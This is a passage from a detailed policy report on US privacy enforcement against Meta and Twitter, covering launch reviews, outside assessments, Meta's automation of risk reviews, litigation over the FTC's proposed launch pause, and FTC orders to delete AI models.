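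The settlement also released Facebook, its officers and its directors from all claims that they had violated the 2012 Order before June 12, 2019, including claims the FTC did not know about. It also covered consumer protection claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act that the agency knew about, but did not list them. Chopra could not find another FTC order with such a broad release. He believed the FTC already had enough evidence to charge Zuckerberg, whom it had never questioned under oath. Simons suggested that the agency had obtained more by settling than it would have by pursuing Zuckerberg's testimony.

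Investors later sued Facebook's leaders for $8 billion over the company's privacy failures. At the trial in July 2025, former director Jeffrey Zients denied that the board had agreed to the $5 billion payment to protect Zuckerberg, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *Trial Begins as Meta Investors Try to Recoup $8 Billion* (2025).

Later events strengthened the majority's argument for settling. Chopra wanted the FTC to recover Facebook's gains under Section 13(b), but the Supreme Court's AMG ruling ended that option in April 2021, when a contested case might well still have been in court. The FTC could still have sought civil penalties, but it would have lost one of its main claims for money.

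The release of individuals is harder to defend, because the FTC could have asked for a narrower release without going to trial. Chopra pointed out that the Department of Justice had repeatedly settled with companies while keeping its right to pursue individuals. Facebook might have refused such a term. But the FTC released executives from responsibility under the old order when it was about to rely on the same executives' signatures to make the new one work.

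## 2020–2026: How the launch reviews worked at Facebook and Twitter

Facebook began reviewing launches under the 2020 Order in October 2020. The review records are not public, so most of what outsiders know comes from the company's announcements, a heavily redacted Assessment and leaked documents. Twitter accepted a similar duty in 2022, and former employees have testified about what happened to its reviews after Elon Musk bought the company.

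### Who reviews a launch and who decides

A Facebook product team starts a review by describing what it wants to build. A privacy program manager then consults lawyers, security specialists and staff from areas such as public policy and product marketing. Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product* describes the aim as "consensus-based risk mitigation solutions." Meta has said that if the group cannot agree, the case goes to senior leaders and, as a last resort, to Zuckerberg.

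Requiring consensus gives privacy staff some power, because they can hold up a launch by refusing to agree. It also puts them under pressure to compromise with colleagues who want to release the product. Until 2025, Meta could not send an update to its billions of users without approval from its risk assessors, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR investigation. This was stricter than the order, which allows a review to end with only a recommendation.

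Approval often comes with conditions, and Meta has said that it checks the code against them before launch. In the Yearbook example, this check could show whether the software deletes a teenager's face template when the teenager turns the tool off, which a review based only on the product team's description could not.

Checking code is much harder when many systems use the same data. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* (2023) quotes a witness who said that establishing that a feature never used a certain piece of data requires you to "make your way down the long tail of things," meaning the many minor systems that few people use. Meta has built software that divides large privacy projects into tasks and assigns them to the responsible teams (Meta, 2025). Managers can then see which tasks are unfinished, but the list may leave out necessary work if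 the analysis behind it was flawed.

### Meta's figures on its reviews

In 2023, Meta's prelaunch reviews covered an average of 1,200 products and features per month, according to Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy*. By January 2025, the average was 1,400 products, features and data practices per month, Meta (2025) reported. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) gives the latest figure, "tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews each year." This total covers more than privacy, so it does not show whether the number of privacy reviews has risen or fallen since 2025.

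In January 2024, Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) put the company's spending on privacy since 2019 at $5.5 billion and its privacy staff at more than 3,000. A year later, Meta gave the total as $8 billion. The increase of $2.5 billion in one year is about double the earlier yearly average, so Meta either spent much more on privacy in 2024 or began to count more of its costs as privacy spending. Meta's web page *Privacy Progress Update* also gives figures of more than $8 billion and over 3,000 people.

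These numbers suggest that the reviews are more than a token effort. But $8 billion over about five and a half years is less than $1.5 billion a year, and Meta's annual revenue is now more than $200 billion. The money also pays for much besides reviews, such as the work of more than 800 engineers who were rebuilding parts of Meta's infrastructure in 2023 to protect data better. Like EY's letter on Google, Meta's announcements about the volume of reviews don't show how many launches the reviewers rejected or approved only with changes.

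### Protiviti's first Assessment

Facebook replaced PwC with Protiviti, a consulting firm owned by the staffing company Robert Half. Protiviti's first Assessment covered the six months from October 25, 2020, and was more than 230 pages long. The news service MLex obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request, and Swift (2021) described it in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*.

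Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and did not rely on management's assertions. This corrected the main defect of PwC's assessments, which was that Facebook had written the criteria. Facebook also seems to have taken the new order seriously. A person familiar with the work told MLex that senior leaders had decided to rebuild the privacy program from scratch instead of adding to the one they had under the 2012 Order.

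Protiviti found the new program's scope and structure "logical and appropriately comprehensive." The main elements of an effective program were in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary." But the firm also concluded that, because of the gaps it found, "substantial additional work is required," along with more investment, and that Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas.

In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) responded to three general criticisms by promising to make its central privacy department more independent, to get staff throughout the company to document compliance rigorously, and to automate more of its safeguards. Independence was an obvious concern because Michel Protti was both the chief privacy officer for products and the officer responsible for compliance with the order. He reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Zuckerberg. The board's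 privacy committee, an additional check, met the Assessor four times during the six months.

Facebook disclosed much more of the Assessment's praise than its criticism. Protti wrote in the letter that the Assessment confirmed the order was a "watershed moment" for the company. In its public summary, Facebook reported that the key elements were in place and listed the areas for improvement, but left out the finding that substantial work remained. Two years later, Meta called the criticisms the kind of "improvement opportunities" an assessor would expect in a new program, and said it had complied with all the order's requirements after the first Assessment.

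Meta had a point about timing, since six months is a short time for a company of its size to build a program. An Assessor can also find a weakness without finding a violation. But Facebook had already run a privacy program for eight years under the 2012 Order, and new launches reached users throughout the six months in which Protiviti found these gaps.

### What the FTC blacked out

The FTC redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge how well Protiviti did its work. It removed the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and people it interviewed, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (2021). It also removed the details of the gaps. Facebook's letter compared the scale of Protiviti's work with that of PwC's 2015–2017 assessment, but the FTC redacted that comparison too.

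One passage apparently concerns the launch reviews, though the FTC blacked out the name of the process. Protiviti examined how changes entered the process, how reviewers identified risks and chose safeguards, and how Facebook enforced those safeguards. These are the right things to test, but the results are missing, so readers can't tell from the passage how well the reviews worked.

Meta told MLex that the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from Meta and the Assessor, and that they protected confidential business information. A 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, helped the company. According to MLex, it requires the FTC to accept a company's view of what is confidential unless the agency can prove that the company does not treat the information that way. Some secrecy is reasonable, because hackers could use a list of unrepaired weaknesses,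 but it is harder to see how they could use the number of interviews.

The readable parts show that Facebook had created the procedures the order required, including processes for getting users' consent before creating facial recognition templates and for preventing the use of security phone numbers in advertising. Alan Butler of EPIC accepted that Facebook had made its service more manageable for users, but argued that it had not fundamentally changed its business of collecting data about what people say and where they go online. A launch review would not change that business, because it applies only to new or modified practices.

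The public knows much less about the later Assessments. The second covered the two years to April 2023, and Meta said shortly afterwards that the work had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours. At its stated rate, Meta would have reviewed nearly 29,000 launches in that time, which would have given the auditors about seven hours for each if they had examined nothing else. They also had to cover subjects such as outside apps, so they must have examined many launches briefly or only as part of a sample.

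Meta predicted that the second Assessment would find "substantial progress," but it did so before the report was finished, while it was fighting the FTC's proposal to tighten the order. The third Assessment period ended in April 2025, just as Meta was changing how it reviewed launches. The FTC published an account of the privacy program in 2023, but most of it is redacted.

### Products that reviews changed, and problems they missed

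It is hard to find a named product that a review delayed, changed or stopped. Meta's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) credits the company's "revamped Privacy Review process" with helping several products respect people's privacy, including Shops, the student network Facebook Campus, the Accounts Center and changes to public groups. This list reveals little about how strict the reviewers were, because Facebook was unlikely to advertise a product they had rejected.

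The best evidence that reviews affected launches is that Meta later tried to restrain the reviewers. In early 2025, Meta wrote in a memo that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches and that it would reconsider some earlier decisions, according to TheFly's summary of a report in The Information. Meta also described some of its practices as "risk-averse" in the memo. It would have had no need to limit the privacy teams' power to delay launches if they had never used it. But the memo does not show whether the delays had protected users or merely wasted time.

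Some products caused privacy problems despite the order. In April 2025, Meta launched an app for its AI assistant that let users share their conversations in a public feed. Within weeks, journalists found medical and legal questions in the feed, including some from people who seemed not to realize that others could read them. Meta pointed out that conversations stayed private unless users chose to share them, and added a clearer warning.

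The order required Meta to review this app before launch, including whether its notice to users was adequate. The reviewers may have overlooked the risk that people would share by accident, or they may have noticed it and judged the sharing screen clear enough. The Privacy Review Statement, if Meta wrote one, should show which happened, but it is not public. Facebook's best-documented coding errors, which the FTC cited in 2023, can't be used to assess the new reviews, because engineers made those errors in 2018 and 2019, before the new reviews began.

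### Automated risk reviews

In the spring of 2025, Meta began to replace most of its human reviews with software. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. If it automated 90% of its 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, people would examine about 140.

Under the new process, the product team answers a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies risks and lists requirements for addressing them, which the team must verify it has met before launch. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more advice, but no longer by default. According to the documents, the product team decides whether people review its project.

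Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts still handled "novel and complex issues," and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to remain with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

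Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts." Meta judged them partly by how quickly they launched products, and earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises. A team that wants a quick decision has a reason to describe its product as routine, and may not give the AI system a fact that would have worried an expert. Meta's audits could catch such omissions only if the auditors looked at the product as well as the team's answers.

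There is a reasonable case for giving product teams more responsibility. Protiviti observed in 2021 that product teams carry out the daily controls on their own products in nearly all effective privacy programs. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told NPR that companies that want both speed and quality have to use more AI, with human checks. Software can examine thousands of small changes without fatigue and might reliably catch obvious mistakes, such as the removal of a privacy warning.

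The order probably allows much of this, since it does not require a person to conduct the basic review, and a questionnaire with an automated decision could record everything that review needs. But if software writes the reasons in a Privacy Review Statement and a busy manager approves them, the document may be complete even though nobody has seriously considered a safer design.

In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting staff who did this work in its risk organization. Protti told employees that Meta had made progress with automated controls and no longer needed as many people in some roles. Automation need not weaken reviews if the remaining experts can concentrate on the difficult cases, but with fewer experts, Meta is less able to check whether the software has sorted those cases correctly.

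By March 2026, Meta had extended the system so that it could fill in documents in advance, point out the requirements that applied to a product, and scan proposals for possible problems and gaps in the code before testing began. Meta compared it to a risk detector that is always on, and said that experts reviewed the safeguards it recommended. An early scan could improve on the old process, because a team can change a design with less work before it has built the product.

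EPIC had argued the previous September that AI was not suited to assessing risks. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) described the change as another case of a large technology company putting profit first. AI models have improved so much since then that general doubts about their competence are less persuasive. The stronger objection is that the system is not independent of Meta, which chooses it, writes its instructions and decides which cases it may settle. A better model will therefore not make the review stricter if Meta wants more launches approved.

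### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico won a far larger penalty from Meta than the FTC had, largely for the conduct that led to the 2020 Order. The state sued in 2021 over Facebook's public statements, and on September 25, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found 26 of 29 statements misleading. The statements concerned users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and its promised investigation of apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) attributes more than 18.1 million of about 43.9 million violations to statements about the investigation.

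Jurors could count one violation for every New Mexican Facebook could reasonably have expected a statement to reach. The state did not have to prove that any of them had seen the statement or relied on it. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the total was about $219.5 billion. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The FTC's 2019 settlement came to about $5.56 per page view, roughly a hundredth as much.

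The judge found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. It had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands, as Hendricks reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026). Its investigation was "willfully ineffective," according to passages quoted in Smalley's *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (2026). When Facebook promised a thorough investigation, it knew that it could not conduct one, partly because it had kept poor records and had not vetted developers before giving them data.

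These findings are weak evidence of how well the launch reviews worked. The 26 statements date from May 24, 2010, to August 18, 2021, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). Facebook had to have its new reviews in place from late October 2020, so they were required for less than ten months of the more than 11 years covered. The jury also decided whether Facebook had misled consumers, and did not have to decide whether it had reviewed its products properly or complied with the FTC's order.

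The case shows that launch reviews can miss public promises. A promise to investigate apps is arguably not a product, service or practice that needs a review, so a reviewer might check every new feature and never see a speech in which Zuckerberg promised something the company could not do. The order separately forbids misleading statements about privacy, but it does not require anyone to check privacy statements before they are published.

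The ruling also supports the argument that written records are valuable evidence. The judge relied on internal warnings to show that Facebook had acted willfully. He also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote "obviously don't encourage it" about giving people a chance to change their privacy settings. New Mexico had to obtain such documents through a five-year lawsuit, whereas the FTC can request Meta's launch reviews.

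Meta has said it will appeal and has called the case a "tax on speech." It argued that the state had not proved that any consumer was misled, and asked the judge to limit the penalty to $3.45 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). According to Schuettler's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026), Meta's lawyers also called the state's evidence outdated and said that in five years New Mexico had found only one other data breach. That argument is more relevant to how Facebook behaves now than to whether its earlier statements were true.

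The penalty may shrink or disappear on appeal. Meanwhile, it accrues 15% interest a year, or about $10.3 million a day. About 45 days of interest equals the $459 million that Meta agreed in August to pay other states over Cambridge Analytica. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the ruling (Schuettler, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The judge has not yet ruled on New Mexico's request for an independent monitor, which could affect Meta's future conduct more directly than the money.

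### Twitter's order and Musk's launches

From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target advertisements. Facebook had also been accused of doing this. More than 140 million Twitter users had provided this information. The FTC and the Department of Justice alleged that Twitter had broken a 2011 FTC order about security. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accept a new order for 20 years.

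The new order requires a privacy review, with a written report, before Twitter introduces a product or service that collects users' private information. It also requires regular tests, outside assessments and an annual certification by a senior officer. Twitter has to report incidents that affect 250 or more users, half the threshold in Facebook's order. Neither company needs outside approval for a launch.

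Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and laid off about half of its employees a week later. On November 9, the company launched a new version of Twitter Blue, a subscription that gave a verification badge to anyone who paid about $8 a month. Impostors bought badges, and one posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended the subscription within days and relaunched it in December.

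Twitter's heads of privacy, security and compliance resigned the day after the launch. According to The Verge, a company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers would now have to certify that their own work complied with the FTC's order. Meta gave its product teams a similar responsibility in 2025, but Twitter made the change in days, after losing many of the people who knew the rules. The FTC said publicly that it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern."

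The best evidence about the review comes from a government court filing. In July 2023, Twitter, by then called X, asked a federal court to end or change the order and to spare Musk from testifying. The government opposed the request in September and cited depositions of former employees. They testified that Twitter had launched the new subscription so quickly that staff did not follow the company's required process for the security and privacy review. A magistrate judge rejected X's request in November.

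X argued that the FTC was harassing the company and had tried to influence its outside assessor, EY. The government denied this and said the agency had asked questions because of the layoffs, resignations and hurried launches. The former employees gave evidence under oath, but some had left on bad terms, and the filing was one side's argument. No court ruled on whether the Twitter Blue launch violated the order.

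A proper privacy review might not have prevented the impersonations, because they did not depend on the misuse of private data. Twitter's trust and safety team warned before the launch that impostors would buy badges, according to the newsletter Platformer, but the company went ahead. Even when a launch review gives managers an accurate warning, neither Twitter's order nor Facebook's requires them to follow it.

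In another case, Twitter's employees did stop a probable violation. In December 2022, Musk told staff to give outside journalists extensive access to the company's internal systems. Security employees instead arranged for a colleague to operate the systems for the journalists. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, told Congress in February 2024 that following Musk's instructions would have violated the order and that the employees were right to intervene. The order gave them a legal reason to refuse the owner's instruction, which may be its clearest benefit at Twitter. That benefit depends on the company employing people who know the order and are willing to cite it.

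### The lack of a comparison group

Nobody knows how many privacy failures Facebook or Twitter would have had without launch reviews. Comparing Facebook before and after 2020 is unreliable because European privacy law became much stricter in 2018, Apple began to restrict tracking on iPhones in 2021, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal would have pushed Facebook to improve even without the order. Counting known failures is also misleading, because a company with better reviews may find and report more of them.

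Comparisons with other companies have a similar problem. The FTC imposed reviews on Facebook and Twitter because they had allegedly broken earlier orders, so the two companies may already have been more prone to failures than their competitors. The reviews could therefore have helped even if the two companies continued to have more failures.

Sudden changes inside one company are more informative. At Twitter, the owner and much of the staff changed while the order stayed the same, and the review broke down within two weeks. This is strong evidence that a written requirement depends on the people who carry it out, but it is only one case, and the new owner was unusually willing to take risks.

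Meta's automation could provide a better test. If the company really kept European decisions under separate oversight, researchers could compare how often similar features caused privacy problems in Europe and elsewhere, before and after the spring of 2025. Differences in laws and products would complicate the comparison, but it would be far better than counting scandals.

The FTC can already obtain much of the data for such a study by requesting Meta's quarterly lists of privacy decisions. It could use them to calculate what share of launches the reviewers approved, approved with conditions or rejected, and whether those shares changed when software took over. It could publish the totals without naming any products.

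## 2023–2026: The FTC's proposal to stop Meta's launches until an assessor approves

On May 3, 2023, the FTC proposed to halt all of Meta's launches whenever the Assessor found a material gap in the company's privacy program. It made the proposal in an order to show cause, a notice that the agency intends to change an existing order, which the company may contest. The FTC sought to replace the 2020 Order with a stricter one and did not seek a penalty. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* justifies this unusual step by noting that this was the third time the agency had dealt with Meta's privacy failures. Meta has fought the proposal ever since, and it has not taken effect.

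### The launch pause

Under Part X of the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*, Meta could introduce a new or modified product, service or feature only if the latest Assessment showed that its privacy program met every requirement and had no material gaps or weaknesses. If the Assessment showed material gaps, all launches would stop until the Assessor confirmed in writing to the FTC that Meta had "fully remediated" them.

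Under the clause, a clean Assessment is enough for Meta to release a product, and Meta needs the Assessor's written confirmation only after a bad one. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* describes the clause more strictly, as if Meta always needed that confirmation before it released anything.

The proposal would allow two exceptions. Meta could still fix security flaws and repair code, as long as it added no new product or service. It could also launch a product whose only purpose was to protect users' information, if it told the FTC 30 days in advance and the Assessor approved.

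Under the 2020 Order, Meta can keep launching products while it addresses the Assessor's criticisms. Under the proposed Part X, the same criticisms could have stopped all launches at once. At Meta's 2023 rate of about 1,200 reviews a month, a three-month pause would have delayed about 3,600 products and features.

A pause could easily have lasted much longer. Protiviti's first Assessment reached the FTC in July 2021, and according to Meta, some of its findings were still open two years later. If Part X had been in force and any of those findings had counted as material, it would have blocked almost all of Meta's launches for two years.

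The pause would also have depended on the state of the whole program, not the risks of any particular product, so it could have stopped thousands of harmless launches. In the Yearbook example, a gap in how Meta monitors outside apps would have stopped the launch even if Yearbook shared nothing with apps. After a clean Assessment, Yearbook could have launched without any outsider reviewing it. The proposal also kept the wording that lets a launch review end in only a recommendation, so a manager could still have overruled reviewers who wanted to reject a dangerous product.

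Part X also has drafting problems. It requires the program to meet every requirement, but the Assessor can lift the pause only by confirming that Meta has fixed material gaps. If Meta failed a requirement in a minor way, it might have to wait up to two years for the next Assessment. Part X also doesn't specify what happens before the first Assessment of the new program, which could take 420 days: 180 to set up the program, 180 to observe it and 60 to write the report. The FTC presumably didn't intend to block Meta's launches for 14 months however well it complied.

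### How the pause would change the Assessor's incentives

The proposed order does not define "material," so Meta's ability to launch anything would depend on how the Assessor interpreted the word. Meta would still choose and pay the Assessor. Halting launches would cost Meta far more than the Assessor's fee, so the Assessor would be under great pressure to describe a serious gap as minor.

But the FTC can already reject Meta's choice of assessor before each Assessment, so a firm that wanted the FTC's approval for another two years would have to avoid looking lenient.

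Once a pause began, the Assessor might become too cautious. If it confirmed that Meta had fixed a gap and the same safeguard then failed, it would have misinformed a federal agency. The Assessor would lose very little by waiting another month to be sure, and Part X sets no deadline for its decision.

The proposal would give Meta a strong reason to repair its program quickly, which the 2020 Order arguably does not. But it would also give Meta a reason to hide problems. Meta could still keep legally privileged documents from the Assessor, and employees who now report weaknesses to the Assessor might hesitate if a report could delay every team's launch.

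### Changes to the reviews themselves

The FTC also proposed less drastic changes, several of which would have corrected weaknesses in the 2020 Order's launch reviews.

| Subject | 2020 Order | 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that reviewers consider | Privacy, confidentiality and integrity of information | Also security, and harms from using the information, such as emotional distress, discrimination and financial loss |
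| New safeguards for risky launches | No specific date | In place by the day users get the product |
| Test of the safeguards | At least once every 12 months | For risky launches, also within 60 days of launch, with any further safeguards within 90 days |
| Changes that skip review | No list | A list of product changes, with the reason why each did or did not need a review |
| Companies covered | Facebook and WhatsApp named, without the usual words on affiliates | All subsidiaries and affiliates that Meta controls |
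| Chief executive's certification | Sent to the FTC | Also published on Meta's website |

Under these terms, Yearbook's reviewers could no longer ignore a cosmetic surgery filter's effect on teenagers' mental health, since the filter uses their photos. If the team forgot to delete face templates, the test within 60 days should reveal the mistake by September 4, instead of up to a year after launch. Meta would also have to explain why it needed each type of information and why it couldn't delete that information sooner.

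These changes would probably have improved the reviews while burdening Meta far less than the pause. However, the FTC proposed them together with a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta counted more than 800 changes in total, so its lawyers could attack the proposal as an entirely new order.

### The FTC's evidence

The FTC relied mainly on Protiviti's first Assessment, which had found that the new program still needed substantial work. The FTC argued that the most serious deficiencies and the "sheer number" of gaps posed substantial risks to the public. Its detailed findings run to more than 1,000 paragraphs, but it blacked out most of the information about the gaps. The public version of the order to show cause omits the text under the heading "Privacy Review", so outsiders cannot tell what the FTC thought was wrong with the launch reviews. The agency disclosed that Meta's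 problems in managing outside companies were in the same areas that had led to the previous case.

The other two charges concerned false statements to users. In April 2018, a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook announced that an app would lose access to a user's data if that person had not used the app for 90 days. In some cases, Facebook kept sharing nonpublic data with such apps until June 2020.

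Facebook had also promised parents that children using Messenger Kids, its chat app for under-13s, could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. Because of a coding error, the Android app did not check whether the members of a new group chat were approved to talk to each other. Two other errors let people add unapproved contacts to children's video calls.

| Fault | Dates | Order in force |
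|---|---|---|
| Inactive apps | April 2018 to June 2020 | 2012 Order, then 2020 Order from April 27, 2020 |
| Messenger Kids group chats | June 2018 to July 2019 | 2012 Order |
| Messenger Kids video calls | November 2018 to January 2019, and May to July 2019 | 2012 Order |
| Gaps that Protiviti found | October 2020 to April 2021 | 2020 Order, with launch reviews required |

Only the gaps Protiviti found date from after the new reviews began, so the other faults are not evidence that those reviews failed. The 2019 settlement released Meta from claims through June 12, 2019, so the FTC could still have sought a penalty under the 2012 Order for only about three weeks of the Messenger Kids errors.

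Practical tests before launch might have caught these faults. A tester could have simulated 90 days without using an app and checked whether it still received data, or tried to create a group chat between two children whose parents had not approved them as contacts. As with the Google+ flaw, a review of the intended design would probably have missed both.

### Meta's reply

Meta (2024) argued in its April response that a gap in a privacy program is not a violation, because the 2020 Order tells the Assessor to look for gaps and requires management to plan how to fix them. It added that Protiviti had measured the program against a broader standard than the order. For example, Meta had extended its privacy training to interns and contractors, although the order required it only for employees. The FTC also criticized how Meta monitored certain app developers, but the order had given the company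 until October 2021 to do this, six months after the Assessment period ended.

Meta also argued that the findings were out of date. It said Protiviti had since confirmed that Meta had fixed all the problems found in the first Assessment, and had found no gaps in the vast majority of safeguards in the second. According to Meta, the FTC issued its order only hours before FTC staff were due to hear a preview of the second Assessment. This criticism is serious because the FTC had had the first Assessment for 22 months and could have based its case on current evidence by waiting until the summer. But the second Assessment evidently found some gaps too, and the redactions hide how serious they were.

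Meta said it had found and reported the coding errors itself and told users about them. The Messenger Kids errors affected about 0.5% of the app's users, and Meta fixed them within a day of finding them. Meta had reported them to the FTC before the government filed its complaint in July 2019, so it is hard to argue that they were a change in circumstances since the settlement. The FTC then investigated, and last contacted Meta about these errors and the inactive apps in March 2022, more than a year before it raised them again.

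Meta was less convincing when it denied that these faults made its statements misleading. It pointed out that it warns of technical errors in its terms of service and that reasonable people know software has bugs. But a parent who reads that only approved contacts can reach a child will reasonably rely on that promise. The FTC's test for deception does not require intent, though hardly any software company could comply if every bug that broke a promise counted as deception.

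Meta opposed the launch pause using a report by Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who had monitored Volkswagen's compliance for the Justice Department. Thompson argued that a good program constantly finds its own weaknesses, and that an Assessment that lists no gaps should make regulators suspicious. He said that if the FTC punished a company for gaps, the company would report fewer of them and other companies would refuse to accept outside monitors. He also argued that the Assessor would take over decisions that belong to Meta's directors, who owe duties to its shareholders.

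Meta's best objection was that the pause had little connection to the problem it was supposed to solve. A gap in safeguards that affected only Instagram would also block improvements to WhatsApp. Unlike the launch reviews, the pause was not limited to products that handle users' information, so on a literal reading Meta could not have changed a font size. The FTC could have avoided this by pausing only launches that depended on the faulty safeguard.

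Meta's broadest argument was that companies would have little reason to settle with the FTC if it could add to the terms afterward. Meta had negotiated its settlement for more than a year, paid $5 billion, and accepted terms that the FTC itself said it could not have won in court. In Meta's view, later commissioners who disliked the deal now wanted to keep its benefits and impose new duties.

### The FTC's power to change a consent order

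Meta argued that Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Commission change only orders issued after a hearing, and that a consent order is a contract that one side cannot rewrite alone. Facebook's 2011 agreement had allowed the FTC to modify the resulting order in the same way as other orders, but the 2020 Order contained no such term. Meta's lawyer James Rouhandeh said at the Commission's oral argument that one had to assume the omission was intentional, according to the FTC's (2024) transcript.

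The Commission rejected these arguments on January 10, 2025, in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. It reasoned that it can modify any order issued under Section 5, and that this includes consent orders because it would otherwise have had no authority to issue them. The Commission also held that the 2011 agreement was still in force and contained Meta's consent to later changes. This argument is weaker, because the 2019 settlement was a separate bargain with a much higher price.

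The Commission answered Meta's complaint about the $5 billion by saying that the payment settled past violations and did not protect the company from later changes to the order. It also said that its power is limited because it has to justify a change, hold hearings if important facts are in dispute, and defend the result if Meta appeals. It did not decide whether the facts justified changing Meta's order.

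Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become the FTC's chairman, agreed that the agency had this power. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson Concurring in Part* (2025), he objected only to how his colleagues had answered Meta's claim that the FTC was trying to enforce the order, which only courts may do. The FTC had used the word "enforcement" loosely, he wrote, but changing an order is not enforcement because it cannot compel a company to obey. Ferguson was right in law, since the FTC would have to go to court if Meta ignored a ban on launches, though in practice the ban would put enormous pressure on Meta to obey.

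His agreement meant the FTC would probably keep claiming this power after the change of administration. Even so, Swift (2025) warned in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement* that the FTC might be years away from imposing new sanctions.

### The dispute over whose order it is

Meta had meanwhile asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who approved the 2019 settlement, to stop the FTC from changing the 2020 Order. That order, which required the launch reviews, had begun as a long attachment to the five-page court order. In November 2023, Kelly ruled that the attachment was not part of the court's order, so he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's proposed changes. Meta then filed a second lawsuit, claiming that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional, partly because the agency acted as both prosecutor and judge. In March 2024, a different judge and then an appeals court refused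 to halt the FTC's proceeding while that lawsuit continued.

Meta did better in its appeal against Kelly's ruling. On May 16, 2025, the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that the attachment was part of the court's order after all. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Randolph (2025) found the documents themselves unclear, because the attachment carried the FTC's heading and docket number but stated on its first page that "this Court" had jurisdiction. The judges relied mainly on Kelly's 2020 opinion approving the settlement, in which he repeatedly described the detailed duties as part of the court's order.

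The appeals court decided only that Kelly had jurisdiction, and sent the case back so that he could consider Meta's arguments for the first time. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a summary on the legal blog Notice & Comment, goes further than the ruling in concluding that the FTC can no longer modify the order on its own.

The ruling in Meta's favor could make it harder for the FTC to add new duties, but it could also make it easier for the government to punish breaches of the existing ones. If the launch reviews are part of a court order, Kelly can enforce them directly, and he warned Facebook in 2020 that further violations could bring a harsher penalty.

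Meta renewed its request to stop the FTC from reopening the order. The government opposed the request in April 2026, arguing that when Meta settled, the law already let the Commission modify its own orders, subject to later review by an appeals court (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). At a November 12, 2026 hearing covered by Law360, Meta again argued that the court has exclusive jurisdiction. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

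The answer will determine how easily the government can update the order, for example to deal with Meta's automated reviews, which the 2019 negotiators probably did not plan for. If Meta wins, the FTC will probably have to persuade a judge before it can add rules for automated reviews. If the FTC wins, it can go ahead with its proposal, but it will still have to show that evidence from 2018 to 2021 justifies a new order.

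### The states' settlement of August 2026

State governments have changed some of Meta's products without waiting for the FTC. On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in California approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states over social media's harms to young people. The summary of Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* doesn't mention an outside monitor or conditions on future launches, though the settlement may include them. The settlement's ban on cosmetic surgery filters is much narrower than the FTC's proposed pause, because it prohibits one harmful feature and lets Meta's other launches continue.

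## 2021–2026: FTC orders on AI products and the investigation of AI developers

The FTC's privacy orders require Google, Meta and X to manage the privacy risks of AI assistants that use people's information, as they must for any other product. The FTC has also settled cases about AI systems themselves, and since the summer of 2026 it has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. As of early December 2026, no AI developer had publicly accepted an order that requires it to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

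### Orders to delete models

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that the company had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. For most users, the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to businesses. Under the settlement, it had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, along with the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

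WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar term in March 2022. Its weight-loss app Kurbo, which was open to children as young as eight, had allegedly collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. It also paid $1.5 million, because children's privacy law carries penalties for a first offence.

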